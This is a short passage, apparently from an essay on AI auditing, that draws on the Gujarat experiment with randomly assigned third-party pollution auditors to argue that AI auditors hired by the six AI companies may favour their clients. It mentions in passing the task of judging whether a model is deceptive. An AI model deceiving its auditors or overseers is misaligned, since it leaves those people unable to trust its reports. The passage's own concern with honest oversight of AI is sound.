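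How a company pays its auditor can matter as much as what the auditor is allowed to see. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported an experiment on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

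The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Judging whether a model is deceptive is also far harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so an AI auditor has more room to resolve doubts in a client's favor. The six AI companies will hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.
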